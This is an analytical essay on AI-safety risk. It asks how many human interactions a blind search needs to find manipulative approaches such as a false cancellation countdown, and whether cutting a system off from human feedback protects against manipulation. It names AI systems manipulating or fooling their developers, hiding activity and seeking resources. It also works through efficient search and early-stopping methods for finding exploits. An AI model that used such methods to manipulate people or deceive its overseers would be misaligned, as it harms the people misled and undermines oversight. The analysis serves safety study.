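# How many human interactions a blind search needs to find ways of manipulating people

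## The claim that a system without feedback from people is protected

An AI system manipulates people when it gets them to do or approve something that they would turn down if they considered it fairly. It can find a manipulative message by trying many messages on people and keeping the ones that work, or by using knowledge of people to work out in advance what will move them. The first method requires contact with people, which developers can limit. For example, they can train a system on physics problems and proofs and keep it away from clicks, ratings and conversations. The hope is that a system that gets no feedback from people never learns to manipulate them.

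How much limiting a system's feedback from people protects against manipulation depends on how many interactions a search needs to find something manipulative when it starts with no understanding of people. If it needs millions, a system whose output a few engineers check now and then probably poses no threat of manipulation, but if it needs only twenty, limiting contact does little to prevent it.

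### One exploit, found in two ways

Suppose a streaming service has a program write the page that subscribers see when they click "cancel". Each version of the page is an *approach* that the program can try on a person. An *interaction* is one subscriber seeing one version. Interactions are the natural measure of what a search needs here, since a cut-off system lacks people and their attention. The *outcome signal* is whatever the program learns from an interaction about how it went. Here it is whether the subscriber stayed, but elsewhere it might be a click, a rating, an approval or a rejection.

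Now suppose one version falsely warns that the subscriber's saved playlists will vanish in ten minutes, and shows a countdown. People who had decided to leave stay because of the warning, and would have left had they known there was no deadline. That version is a *human exploit*, an approach that gets people to do or approve what they would not on fair consideration. Another version offers two months at half price. It may keep just as many subscribers, but it is not an exploit, because people can think the offer over for a week and still want it. The program receives the same signal, "stayed", in both cases, so a program that keeps whatever produces that signal has no basis for keeping the discount and dropping the countdown.

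*Blind search* reaches the clock by trying approaches and keeping those with good outcome signals, without any model of why people react as they do. The program shuffles phrases, colours and buttons, shows each version to some subscribers, drops the versions after which people leave and varies the rest. Nothing in it represents deadlines or the fear of losing things. After enough subscribers the clock is simply the version with the highest score. (Another name for this is black-box search, since the searcher treats the person as a box whose inside it cannot see.)

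*Model-based persuasion* arrives at the same clock by predicting people's reactions from a model that the program learned or that someone built beforehand. A program that has learned from sales manuals and many complaints about sales tactics can predict that people hurry when they stand to lose something. It compares a thousand versions against its predictions without showing any of them to people, then puts the clock on the page for the first subscriber. Its knowledge comes from interactions that took place long before, between other people.

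In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different persuasion strategies and see which ones work, or can build a good predictive model of Bob and search it for actions that lead him to vote for Alice. Christiano considers both techniques powerful for any goal that is easy to measure over a short time. He thinks helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice is a different sort of goal, which trial and error cannot achieve. This difference is part of why exploits are a worry, because it is easier to measure whether someone voted for Alice or stayed subscribed than whether they considered the choice fairly.

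### The argument for keeping human models out

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for systems that know little about people in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Kumar was then a researcher at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was one at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. They use "human model" to mean a model that a system learns from what people say, do or approve, or one that imitates some other part of human thinking. One example would be an accurate predictor of whether people will answer yes or no to descriptions of outcomes.

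In the main example, developers have built a very capable AI and want it to design mass transit for a new city. They are fairly confident, but not certain, that it is safe, so they run it in a sandbox on data from a made-up city, then on data from a more outlandish one to see whether it copes. It produces sensible-looking designs, with metrics and arguments in their favour. The developers must then decide whether to go ahead with the real city.

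Kumar and Garrabrant answer that it depends a good deal on whether the AI contains a model of people. The developers can only check whether the design looks good to them. A system that models tunnels, timetables and passenger flows, but not its judges, can dependably pass that check only by producing a good design. A system that also models the judges can pass by tailoring the design to their judgement. The developers care about the share of good designs among all the designs that look good. Knowledge of the domain adds designs that are good and look good, while knowledge of the judges adds designs that look good whether or not they are, which can lower that share. The danger is greatest where a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one.

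The essay describes the developers as wanting an independent audit. It explains the loss of independence in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. The more the system's outputs have in common with the judgement that audits them, the less evidence a pass provides. Similarly, a student who studied past exam papers can get the same mark as one who studied the material, but the mark is weaker evidence of what the first student knows.

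The essay's argument about manipulation is in a separate part, on bugs. If developers implement a sound design wrongly, the system may do things they would disapprove of, such as breaking into secure systems, hiding its activity or manipulating the developers. All of these are "much easier" with a good psychological model, because the system can use it to infer what mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond. The essay's general point is that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."

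Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, describes a stricter version. The AI's designers would prevent it from modelling any mind in more detail than an approved list allows, partly so that it could not manipulate its programmers. They would rely on its skill with materials and technology to make it useful. A commenter on the entry doubted that anyone would accept so large a loss of usefulness. The commenter also doubted the safety benefit, arguing that if an AI that developers have more or less under control turns dangerous once it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble some other way.

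Kumar and Garrabrant do not call their arguments decisive, and they acknowledge that the advice is hard to follow. A transit system is for people, so the task of designing one contains information about them, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. Kumar and Garrabrant also expect a system that learns in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from human text and video. Language models learn from human text, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found that prompting and training can make them more persuasive.

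### Lacking a model and lacking feedback

This argument concerns what a system knows. If a psychological model makes manipulation much easier, manipulation without one is harder, but the argument doesn't establish how much harder, or that it is impossible. The program behind the cancellation page had no psychological model when it arrived at the clock. It chose which versions to keep based on subscribers' reactions. *Thoughts on Human Models* comes closest to this case in its discussion of developers who reject and debug designs that look bad. By doing this repeatedly, they also select for designs that fool them, though the essay considers this pressure weaker.

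Conversely, a language model can have read a great deal about people before anyone has reacted to anything it wrote. "No feedback from people" and "no knowledge of people" are therefore separate conditions, and developers can meet either one without meeting the other. The transit designer that the 2019 essay recommends comes as close as possible to meeting both. Without further work, the essay's argument doesn't support a claim that a real system is safe because nobody trained it on human reactions, since that claim relies on the feedback condition alone.

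The word "close" is also a problem. A reader commented under the essay that the line about design space sounded like magical thinking, and offered a hypothetical counterexample. Taylor, a data scientist at a police department, wants to train a logistic regression (a simple statistical model) to predict which crimes will never get solved, so that detectives can spend their time on the others. The reader doubted that anyone would advise Taylor against it on the grounds that the model is too close, in design space, to one that attempts the perfect crime.

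The essay does not explain why Taylor's case differs from the counterexample, but the counterexample shows where an explanation might start. The regression is harmless while people use it only to sort case files. If someone adds a procedure that looks for the burglary with the lowest predicted chance of being solved, the same regression does some of the planning. A planner differs from a predictor in having a search, which can be a short piece of code. The reader is right that somebody or something has to add the search, and the essay leaves open how likely that is.

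### Garrabrant and Shah on tasks and feedback

In a February 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Garrabrant gave "close" a more definite meaning (transcript in Bensinger 2021, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*). He still thought that a system that models people might slide into manipulating them, but his main concern was now that an overseer would find it hard to tell modeling people from manipulating them. He guessed that with twenty years of real effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a model thinking superintelligent thoughts about physics from one thinking about humans. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a model that reasons about humans in order to manipulate them from one that reasons about them legitimately. He was therefore interested in physics-like work, where the overseer's rule is simply that the system must not think about people at all. He gave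 "moderate probability" to the claim that such systems are significantly easier to align.

Shah agreed with Garrabrant that some tasks push a system to model people, and that developers should plausibly avoid building systems for those tasks. He would rather see AI do physics and engineering than sales and marketing. But he disagreed about what determines how much a system models people. In Bensinger's transcript, Shah says this depends mainly on what the developers want the system to do, and less on where its training feedback comes from. He thought a physics system could get all its feedback from people and still end up knowing mostly physics.

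Garrabrant pointed out to Shah that some training methods have people judge the system's reasoning as well as its results, and that those judgements contain a lot of information about the people who make them. Shah accepted this and said he had begun the conversation with a stronger claim. He gave rough figures, at least one of which he said he had made up. Feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, but add only about 1% in a sales or marketing system, which would already contain a lot of it.

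If Shah is right, cutting off human feedback changes little for the systems that most need watching. A marketing system would still learn about people from its task, and a physics system would have learned only a little about them from feedback anyway. Shah also worried that a system far more capable than people, with goals of its own, might come to want resources even if it did only science. That would give it a reason to learn about the people around it, perhaps very quickly, even if it knew little about them at first.

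### Three answers, and how to count

Whether scarce feedback protects people has at least three possible answers:

- Scarcity protects. Exploits are so rare among the things a system might try, and people's reactions so noisy, that a blind search needs far more interactions than a cut-off system will ever get.
- A few signals are enough. Perhaps exploits are common, because people are easy to fool in many ways, or perhaps each signal teaches more than it seems to. Then the occasional approval or rejection that any useful system receives would do.
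- It depends on what the system knows at the start. An ignorant system faces the whole search, while a system that has learned from human writing may have most of it behind it before the first interaction.

The number of interactions a blind search needs is roughly the number of approaches it must try times the number of people it must try each one on. The number of approaches depends on the *hit rate*, the share of the approaches a system proposes that are human exploits. With a hit rate of 1 in 1,024, a system that proposes approaches at random tries 1,024 of them on average to find an exploit. The number of people per approach depends on the *success rate*, the share of people on whom a given approach works, and on noise. Some subscribers stay for reasons unrelated to the page, so one person staying is weak evidence that the approach works. If it takes 50 people to tell an approach that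 works from one that doesn't, the search needs an average of 1,024 × 50, or 51,200, interactions.

Prior knowledge reduces the number of interactions a search needs by raising the hit rate. This knowledge can be measured in *bits*, where one bit is the information in one answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question, enough to halve a list of candidates. Finding something that is one in 1,024 takes 10 bits. A system that starts with 7 of those bits has a hit rate of 1 in 8, so its search takes 8 × 50, or 400, interactions.

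The hit rates and the 50 people are invented, but they show how much depends on the last step. A streaming service with 100,000 cancellations a month gets through 51,200 interactions in about two weeks. A transit designer with a dozen engineers looking at its proposals once a week would need about 82 years. With those 7 bits about people, it would need about eight months.

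## How many approaches must be tried, and what one answer rules out

Suppose for now that people's reactions contain no noise, so that showing an approach to one person is enough to find out whether it works. A blind search then needs one interaction for each approach it tries.

A system that proposes approaches at random with a hit rate of p needs 1/p tries on average to get a hit. To see why, call the average m. The system makes one try, and with probability 1 − p it misses and must start over. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p.

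Individual searches vary widely around that average. The chance that n tries all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. With a hit rate of 1 in 1,024, half of all searches succeed within about 710 tries, but a system needs about 3,070 for a 95% chance of success. Developers who want to keep the chance of an exploit below 5% have to stop the system after 52 tries, far fewer than the average of 1,024.

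Such a search has to supply log₂(1/p) *bits of selection*. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an online post, describes a general measure of this kind by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. It converts the probability of doing at least this well by default into bits. For example, getting the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes counts as 2 bits, because the chance of doing at least that well was 2 in 8.

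Commenters on the post objected that the number depends on what counts as the default. Getting a taco, for example, is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. For exploits, the default is whatever the system proposes before any feedback. Finding the cancellation page with the false countdown might take 33 bits for a program that shuffles words, but only 3 bits for one that learned from sales manuals.

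One commenter also imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, yet the first has far more bits by this measure. Bits of selection describe how narrow a target is, and a narrow target isn't always hard to hit.

### Picking the best of many

A common way to apply selection to a language model is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n versions of a message and only the highest-scoring one is kept. Researchers measure the strength of this selection by how far it shifts the output from what the model would normally write. They usually calculate that shift, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives a result in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

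The formula follows from ranking all outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. A single output is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of n outputs falls at position u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that density is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000, this is about 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. That is a little less than log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits because the best of 1,000 outputs lands in the top thousandth only about 63% of the time.

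Several papers had treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) reached the same bound with a different proof. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At best, selection yields the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit as more samples are drawn. The formula is close to the true divergence when the model rarely produces the same output twice. This usually holds for long messages but not for a choice among five button colours, where selection can never supply more than 2.3 bits.

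The number of ratings this kind of selection needs grows quickly. Going from 1,000 versions to a million raises the bound from 8.5 bits to 18.5, so a thousand times as many ratings add only 10 bits. If people do the rating, a million versions require a million interactions.

### Why the shape of the problem matters more than its size

Suppose a cancellation page has ten parts, such as the headline, the deadline and the wording of the button. Each part has ten possible settings, and only one combination is an exploit. A program that sets every part at random gets each part right one time in ten, so its hit rate is 1 in 10 billion, or 33 bits.

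If a page with nine of its ten parts right gets the same reaction as a page with none, the program can't tell that it is getting closer until it finds the whole combination. That takes 10 billion tries on average, more than there are people on Earth. But if each right part keeps people on the page a little longer before they click "cancel", the program can vary the headline until people stay longer, keep that headline, and move on to the deadline. Each part takes about ten tries, so the whole page takes about 100. A service with 100,000 cancellations a month would get through 100 tries in under an hour and 10 billion in about 8,300 years.

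*Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys results on the *black-box complexity* of many kinds of problem. This is the average number of tries that the best possible search needs on the hardest problem in a class, when it can learn about the problem only by trying candidates and seeing their scores. In the standard test problems, the search looks for a hidden string of n yes/no settings, and the problems differ in what the score reveals about that string.

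| What the score shows | Best possible search | Simple evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until every setting is right ("Needle") | (2ⁿ + 1)/2 | at least as many |
| The number of right settings ("OneMax") | between n/log₂ n and 2n/log₂ n | about n log n |
| The number of right settings before the first wrong one, in an unknown order ("LeadingOnes") | about n log log n | about n² |

Apart from the Needle figure, these entries describe growth for large n and leave out smaller terms or constant factors. They still show that the size of the problem matters little by itself. With 100 settings, every row has 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, but Needle requires about 6 × 10²⁹ tries, while the best search for OneMax requires about 15 to 30. Better engineering doesn't help with Needle. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) concludes that no hill-climber or evolutionary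 algorithm can solve it without an exponential number of tries.

LeadingOnes is a test problem that resembles a sales conversation in which the customer hears the closing argument only if the opening went well. According to *The (1+1) Elitist Black-Box Complexity of LeadingOnes* (2016), theorists designed it to test a conjecture that simple evolutionary search needs only about n log n tries whenever a single change can always improve the score. The search turned out to need about n² tries on LeadingOnes.

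Doerr also covers "Jump" problems, where the score rises with each right setting until only a few are wrong, then drops to zero and stays there until all are right. If the drop starts when ℓ settings are still wrong, simple evolutionary search gets stuck with ℓ + 1 wrong and has to change them all at once, which takes on the order of n^(ℓ+1) tries. A scam could work this way if friendly messages steadily built trust, but the victim paid only when the story, the amount and the deadline all fitted together.

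### Searches that use partial success

Evolutionary search is the simplest way to use a graded score. In its most basic form, the program copies the best page so far and changes each of the copy's n parts with probability 1/n. It then shows the copy to someone and replaces the original with it if the copy scores at least as well.

Early on, many changes help, but later most do damage. With ten parts and one still wrong, the copy improves only if the program changes that part (1 chance in 10), picks the right one of nine other settings (1 in 9) and leaves the other nine parts alone (about 39%). That happens about once in 232 tries. *The Right Mutation Strength for Multi-Valued Decision Variables* (2016) gives an upper bound on the average number of tries this kind of search needs with n parts and r settings each, when the score adds up how far each part is from its right setting. The bound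 is e(r − 1)n ln n + (2 + ln 2)e(r − 1)n, or about 1,200 tries for ten parts with ten settings. That is more than the 100 tries needed by a program that changes one part at a time, but far fewer than the 10 billion possible combinations.

*Bandit algorithms* use the results so far to decide which of several options to show next. One popular method, the upper confidence bound, estimates each option's value with a margin of uncertainty and shows the option with the highest plausible value. Another, Thompson sampling, shows each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one, given the results so far. Once an option is clearly poor, both methods rarely show it.

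But in the classic version of the problem, a result for one option contains no information about the others. Russo and Van Roy (2014) point out in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* that effective algorithms then have to sample every option many times. A bandit algorithm that treats each of the 10 billion pages as a separate option therefore doesn't help. One that assumes the parts contribute separately to the result has only 100 settings to learn about, and every result gives it information about ten of them.

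*Gradient estimation* suits approaches that vary smoothly, such as the strength of each of a thousand tendencies in a chatbot's tone. The program nudges all of them at once in a random direction and compares the outcome with and without the nudge. The program then moves in that direction if the nudge helped, or in the opposite direction if it hurt, and moves further when the difference is larger. Over many nudges the errors average out, and the program moves in the direction of steepest improvement.

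In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) compared a search that uses only paired outcomes with one that is given the gradient, which is how the outcome would respond to a small change in each of the d adjustable dimensions. For convex problems, where a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, the error remaining after k steps shrinks in proportion to √d/√k instead of 1/√k, so the search without the gradient needs about d times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. They also proved that no method limited to paired outcomes can do much better.

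The result depends on both outcomes of a pair coming from the same random circumstances. With people, that would mean showing both versions to the same person in the same state of mind, which is impossible once the person has seen the first.

Searching over billions of dimensions can work, although these bounds suggest it is hopeless and researchers long assumed so. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tuned all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only the score of each response. Each round, they made 30 variants of the model by adding random noise to every parameter, scored them, and moved the model towards the noise that had scored above average. On a puzzle that requires building a target number from given numbers, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 10% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning baseline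 reached 32.5%. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more variants per round on networks of a few million parameters or fewer. Training takes many rounds of 30 variants, but it would have been infeasible if the number of variants needed had grown in proportion to the number of parameters.

A likely explanation is that few of those dimensions matter when the search starts from a model that has already learned a lot. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports bringing an 8-billion-parameter model to 91% on a set of grade-school maths problems by training just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. So the d in the bounds may be closer to the number of things left to learn than to the size of the model. If the same holds for persuasion, a model trained on a lot of text about people would need far fewer human interactions than its size suggests. Neither experiment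 tested persuasion, though.

### One answer that bears on many approaches

If exactly one of 1,024 approaches works on a particular person, a system that tries them one at a time, without repeats, needs about 512 interactions on average. This is the Needle problem again, for which the formula in Doerr's survey gives (1,024 + 1)/2 = 512.5, and no blind search can do better on average. Random proposals need 1,024 on average, about twice as many, because they can repeat approaches that have already failed.

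A system that can halve the possibilities with every question needs 10 questions to narrow 1,024 approaches to one. Suppose it knows ten traits that each divide people roughly in half and that together determine which approach works. Some people fear losses more than they enjoy gains, for instance, and some trust experts more than friends. To test for the first trait, the system asks whether the person would rather keep £50 or take a fair chance at £100, and the answer eliminates 512 approaches. The next answer eliminates 256, and after ten answers one approach is left.

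This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem applies only to tries of the candidates themselves, each of which either works or fails. Asking about £50 isn't such a try, since it doesn't persuade anyone of anything. The answer is useful only because the system has a model that connects it to the 1,024 approaches. Without that model, the system would still have all 1,024 to try after getting the answer.

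Knowledge can save interactions in two ways. It can shorten the list of approaches before the first interaction, as when a system that starts with 7 of the 10 bits has only eight approaches left. It can also make each answer rule out more of the list. With eight approaches left, trying them one at a time takes 4.5 interactions on average, while halving the list with each answer takes 3. The second saving is therefore large mainly when many approaches remain after the first.

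In Russo and Van Roy's formal version of the comparison, one of d components is the right one, and an option can mix several components. Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds try only options that might be the best, here single components. Each failure rules out only one component, so in the worst case they need d tries. A method that chooses options for the information they give tests a mix of half the remaining components each time. Each result rules out half of those remaining, so the method finishes in log₂ d tries, which is 10 for d = 1,024.

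In another of their examples, a shop recommends products to a customer whose type it doesn't know, and each product suits one type. The two standard algorithms guess a type and fill the display with products for it, since that would be the ideal display if the guess were right. They need on the order of n rounds for n types. A shop that displays products for m different types needs at most about n/m rounds if customers reliably pick the product that suits them. With 1,024 types and eight products on display, that is 128 rounds, which is fewer than blind trial needs but more than perfect halving needs.

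A system that knows how the score is calculated can sometimes work out the answer without improving on earlier tries. In OneMax, the score is the number of right settings in a string of n settings. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in the 1960s that a searcher can try about n/log n random strings, record their scores, and calculate the only string that fits all of them. Evolutionary search gets the same kind of scores but uses each one only to decide whether to keep a copy, so it needs about n log n tries.

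Black-box complexity counts only tries, not calculation, which may be enormous. Doerr's most extreme example is finding the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other. No known method solves this problem quickly for large networks. But a black-box search needs only about n²/2 tries for n points, because it can test each possible connection and then calculate the answer without any more tries. A system that developers have cut off from people but not from computing power is in a similar position, since it can do a lot of calculation on each reaction it gets.

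### How much one answer can carry

An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes/no answer carries at most one. Finding one approach among 1,024 therefore takes about ten yes/no answers, however clever the system is. Doerr adds that a search can reach this limit only if all the possible answers are equally likely, which they seldom are.

In a blind search, success and failure are far from equally likely. If one of 1,024 approaches works, the first one tried will almost certainly fail, and that failure gives the system only log₂(1,024/1,023), or about 0.0014 bits, of information. Averaged over success and failure according to their probabilities, the first try gives about 0.011 bits. A question that splits the list in half gives one bit, about 90 times as much.

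Training language models on outcomes has the same problem. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning typically gives the model a single score, often just success or failure, for an attempt that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Ordinary training on text provides a signal for every token. *bits per sample*, an essay on the same comparison, adds that for most of training, each sample carries far less information in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training.

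Yes/no scores can lose information through ties. If two variants of a model get the same number of answers right, comparing them doesn't show how to improve the model. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) derives the probability of a tie from the model's starting accuracy, the number of problems in the batch and how strongly the two variants' answers correlate. The formula matched measured tie rates with an average error of 0.02. For models that were already capable, ties were rare enough that two variants per round could work, provided the training code did not rescale the scores. For approaches that work one time in a thousand, almost every comparison would be a tie.

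Why, then, does training work so well on signals that carry so little information? The 2026 post on reinforcement learning tries to explain this puzzle, and the 13 parameters of Morris and colleagues suggest part of an answer. Those parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so in principle 208 well-chosen yes/no answers could specify the whole change to the model. Actual training is far less efficient, but the model had little to learn from outcomes because it had already learned nearly everything else from text.

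More detailed answers can provide more information. A subscriber who picks one of 32 reasons for leaving can provide up to 5 bits, and one who writes a few sentences can provide far more. For example, "It was my daughter's account and she has moved out" shows that most approaches on the list are pointless and suggests a few that might work. In the mathematical extreme, a test problem called BinaryValue, the score is a number whose binary digits show exactly which settings are right. Even with a hundred settings, a search can work out the answer from the first try and use it on the second.

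A system can use only the parts of this that it records and understands. Mayer (2022), in *[Exploratory] What does it mean that an experiment is high bit?*, notes that people usually call an experiment "one-bit" when it has a yes/no question, but that the same trial may produce many other observations. The program behind the cancellation page records "left" and discards the sentence about the daughter. A language model can read that sentence, so it can learn more from the same interaction.

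### Whether exploits come in gradual steps or all at once

This research doesn't show whether finding a human exploit is more like OneMax or more like Needle, because none of it measured how people respond to a partly right exploit. Doerr's survey covers mathematical functions, and Qiu, Morris, Cho and their colleagues tested language models.

One reason to expect gradual steps is that many persuasive devices seem to work separately. A countdown probably still keeps some people from leaving a page with a dull headline. Showing the same version to many people also makes small improvements measurable. Each subscriber either stays or leaves, but the share who stay can rise from 4% to 5%, and a program can build on that rise, but each step then takes many interactions.

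One wrong detail can make a deception fail. A fake bank message fails if it names the wrong bank, and, as with a wrong password, the failure doesn't show whether the rest was right. A near miss may even make later tries harder, because a person who notices the trick will be suspicious of the next message. In the test problems, a failed try never has this effect.

The shape also depends on who answers and how. When an engineer only approves or rejects a transit design, a misleading design with seven of its ten parts right may get the same "no" as an honest but ugly one. If the engineer also writes down what was wrong with the misleading design, the system learns which parts to change.

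An experiment could settle much of this for a particular exploit. Researchers would take a manipulative message known to work, replace its parts with honest ones, singly and in combination, and measure how many people still comply. If compliance dropped a little with each replacement, a search could have found the message step by step. If any single replacement reduced compliance to the level of an ordinary message, the search would have had to find all the parts together. A similar experiment could measure how much free-text replies help a search, by checking how much better a system predicts which approach will work on someone after reading that person's reply. Until someone knows how compliance depends on the parts, a blind search for a ten-part exploit could take anywhere from about 100 interactions to 10 billion.

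## How many people it takes to recognise an approach that works

When people's reactions are noisy, a search has to try each approach on enough people to distinguish its success rate from the rate at which people would comply without it.

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give a rule of thumb that both companies and academics use. Comparing two groups takes about 16σ²/δ² people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the difference to detect. For a yes/no outcome, σ² is q(1 − q), where q is the average success rate of the two groups. If d is the difference between their success rates, the number of people needed in each group is about n = 16 × q(1 − q)/d².

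The 16 comes from choosing 5% significance, so that a test finds a difference between two equally good approaches one time in 20, and 80% power, so that it detects a real difference of size d four times in five. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations of a normal distribution. Adding those two numbers and squaring the result gives 7.84. This doubles to 15.7 because both groups being compared are noisy, and people round that to 16.

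Suppose 5% of subscribers stay after seeing the ordinary page and 6% after seeing a new one. Then q is 5.5%, d is one percentage point, and the rule gives about 8,300 people per approach. If a false countdown instead raises the share from 10% to 60%, q is 35%, d is 50 points, and about 15 people are enough. (The ordinary page needs a group too, but a search can reuse that group for every comparison, so the totals below leave it out.)

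With a hit rate of 1 in 1,000, a search that shows every approach to 15 people needs about 15,000 interactions to find the strong exploit. Finding the weak one takes about 8.3 million. A service with 100,000 cancellations a month would finish the first search in under five days and the second in about seven years.

### Dropping failures early

When exploits are rare, most approaches that pass a test at 5% significance don't work and passed by chance. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, 2014) calculates that if one idea in three works, which was the average across several sets of experiments at Microsoft, a significant result is genuine 89% of the time. If one idea in 500 works, the figure drops to 3.1%. At one in 1,000, the same calculation gives 1.6%.

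A search for strong exploits can avoid most of these false alarms by requiring more people to stay. If the threshold is at least seven of the 15, a dud with a 10% success rate passes about three times in 10,000, while an exploit with a 60% success rate still passes nine times in ten.

The search can also save most of its 15,000 interactions by giving up on approaches sooner. Suppose the program drops an approach the first time someone leaves, and retests on 15 new people any approach that keeps its first two. The cost works out as follows:

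1. Every dud uses one person, and the 10% that succeed use a second, which makes 1.1 people on average. One dud in 100 succeeds twice and goes on to the retest, which adds 0.15. The average dud therefore costs 1.25 interactions.
2. A real exploit succeeds twice in a row only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The program therefore has to come across about 2.8 exploits before one gets through, which means trying about 2,780 approaches.
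3. At 1.25 interactions each, 2,780 approaches cost about 3,500 interactions.

This program discards nearly two thirds of the exploits it comes across, but it needs less than a quarter of the interactions. About 28 ineffective approaches reach the retest. If passing requires six successes out of 15, the chance that at least one of them passes is about 6%, while the real exploit passes 97% of the time.

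Dropping an approach at its first failure is still a little too soon. A success is six times as likely from the exploit as from a dud (60% against 10%), and a failure is 4/9 as likely (40% against 90%). One success and two failures therefore multiply the odds that an approach is the exploit by 6 × 4/9 × 4/9, or about 1.19, so it is still more promising than an untried one. A program that drops approaches only when this factor falls below 1 needs about 2,600 interactions.

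This is a problem in *best-arm identification*, the branch of bandit theory in which only the final choice counts and results along the way earn nothing. Theorists describe a bag of coins in which a share p are "heavy" and come up heads more often than the rest. The player may flip any coin any number of times and wants to find a heavy one with as few flips as possible. Chandrasekaran and Karp, in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (2012), gave an optimal strategy for a player who knows p and both kinds of coin. If d is the difference between the two kinds and δ the chance of error that the player accepts, the expected number of flips is at most proportional to

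(1/d²) × [(1 − p)/p + log((1 − p)(1 − δ)/(pδ))].

The first term in the brackets is the number of approaches that fail for each one that works, and the second is the extra amount needed to limit the chance of error. With p at 1 in 1,000 and a 5% chance of error, the first is 999 and the second is about 10. The second term adds only about 1% to the bound because the player needs strong evidence only about the coin it finally picks.

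*On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (Jamieson, Haas and Recht, 2016) compares adaptive stopping with flipping every coin the same number of times. When the two kinds of coin are hard to tell apart, even the best fixed number needs more flips than adaptive stopping by a factor that grows with log(1/p), and a badly chosen one can need more by a factor of 1/p. The paper also gives adaptive methods that don't need to know in advance how rare or how heavy the heavy coins are, and that come within logarithmic factors of the theoretical minimum number of flips. A system searching for exploits would rarely know the equivalent facts about them, but this apparently protects people very little.

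Even with early stopping, weak exploits take many people to recognise, because the number needed still grows with 1/d². When 94% of people leave after seeing the better page, one person leaving is almost no evidence against it.

### Why many small tests can beat a few large ones

A company that tests ideas on its users has a similar choice to make. It can test a few ideas on many people each, or many ideas on a few. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, show that the better choice depends on whether most of the gains come from typical ideas or from rare, huge successes. (An A/B test shows users one of two versions at random and compares the results.)

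In their model, a company divides a fixed number of users among its ideas, gets a noisy measurement of each idea's effect, and keeps the ideas it now expects to help. It doesn't require statistical significance, because that would mean giving up ideas that are probably good. The share of ideas with a true effect larger than x shrinks in proportion to x⁻ᵃ, where a is the tail exponent. When a is small, the tail is "fat", which means more ideas have very large effects.

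Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) give a short argument for where the dividing line falls in *A/B Testing*, a draft of the same work. If the company keeps only ideas whose measured effect is at least five standard errors above average, it will catch nearly every idea whose true effect is more than seven standard errors above average. The standard error is the typical size of the measurement's noise. It shrinks with the square root of the number of users n, so four times as many users halve the smallest effect that the company reliably catches. The total value of the ideas beyond that point is proportional to n^((a−1)/2).

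If a is above 3, this exponent is above 1, so the first users in a test are nearly worthless and the company should concentrate its users on a few ideas. If a is below 3, the first users are the most valuable, and the company should test every idea briefly, because even a small test is enough to spot the outliers that provide most of the gains.

The draft estimates *a* from about 1,500 tests on Microsoft's search engine Bing, which averaged nearly 20 million users each. For the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, *a* is estimated at 1.15. At 1.15, doubling the number of users in a small test increases its value by only about 5%. The draft calculates that testing 20% more ideas, with correspondingly fewer users for each, would have raised the expected gains by 18.49%.

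Searching for exploits is an extreme case of this, because the system needs only one powerful exploit. It loses nothing by missing a thousand weak ones, so it can use tests far too small to detect them. But that helps only if the effects of persuasion have a fat tail, and Azevedo and his co-authors warn against extending their result to other settings. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) adds that a company testing ten times as many ideas may find that the extra ones are worse on average. This happens when engineers try their best ideas first. A blind search proposes ideas at random, so they don't get worse on average as it continues, though they may be poor from the start.

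### When an exploit works on only a few people

So far we have assumed that the exploit works equally well on everyone. Suppose instead that it raises the success rate from 10% to 60% in only 2% of people and has no effect on the other 98%. The vulnerable share was also 2% in one experiment that trained a language model on simulated users' reactions.

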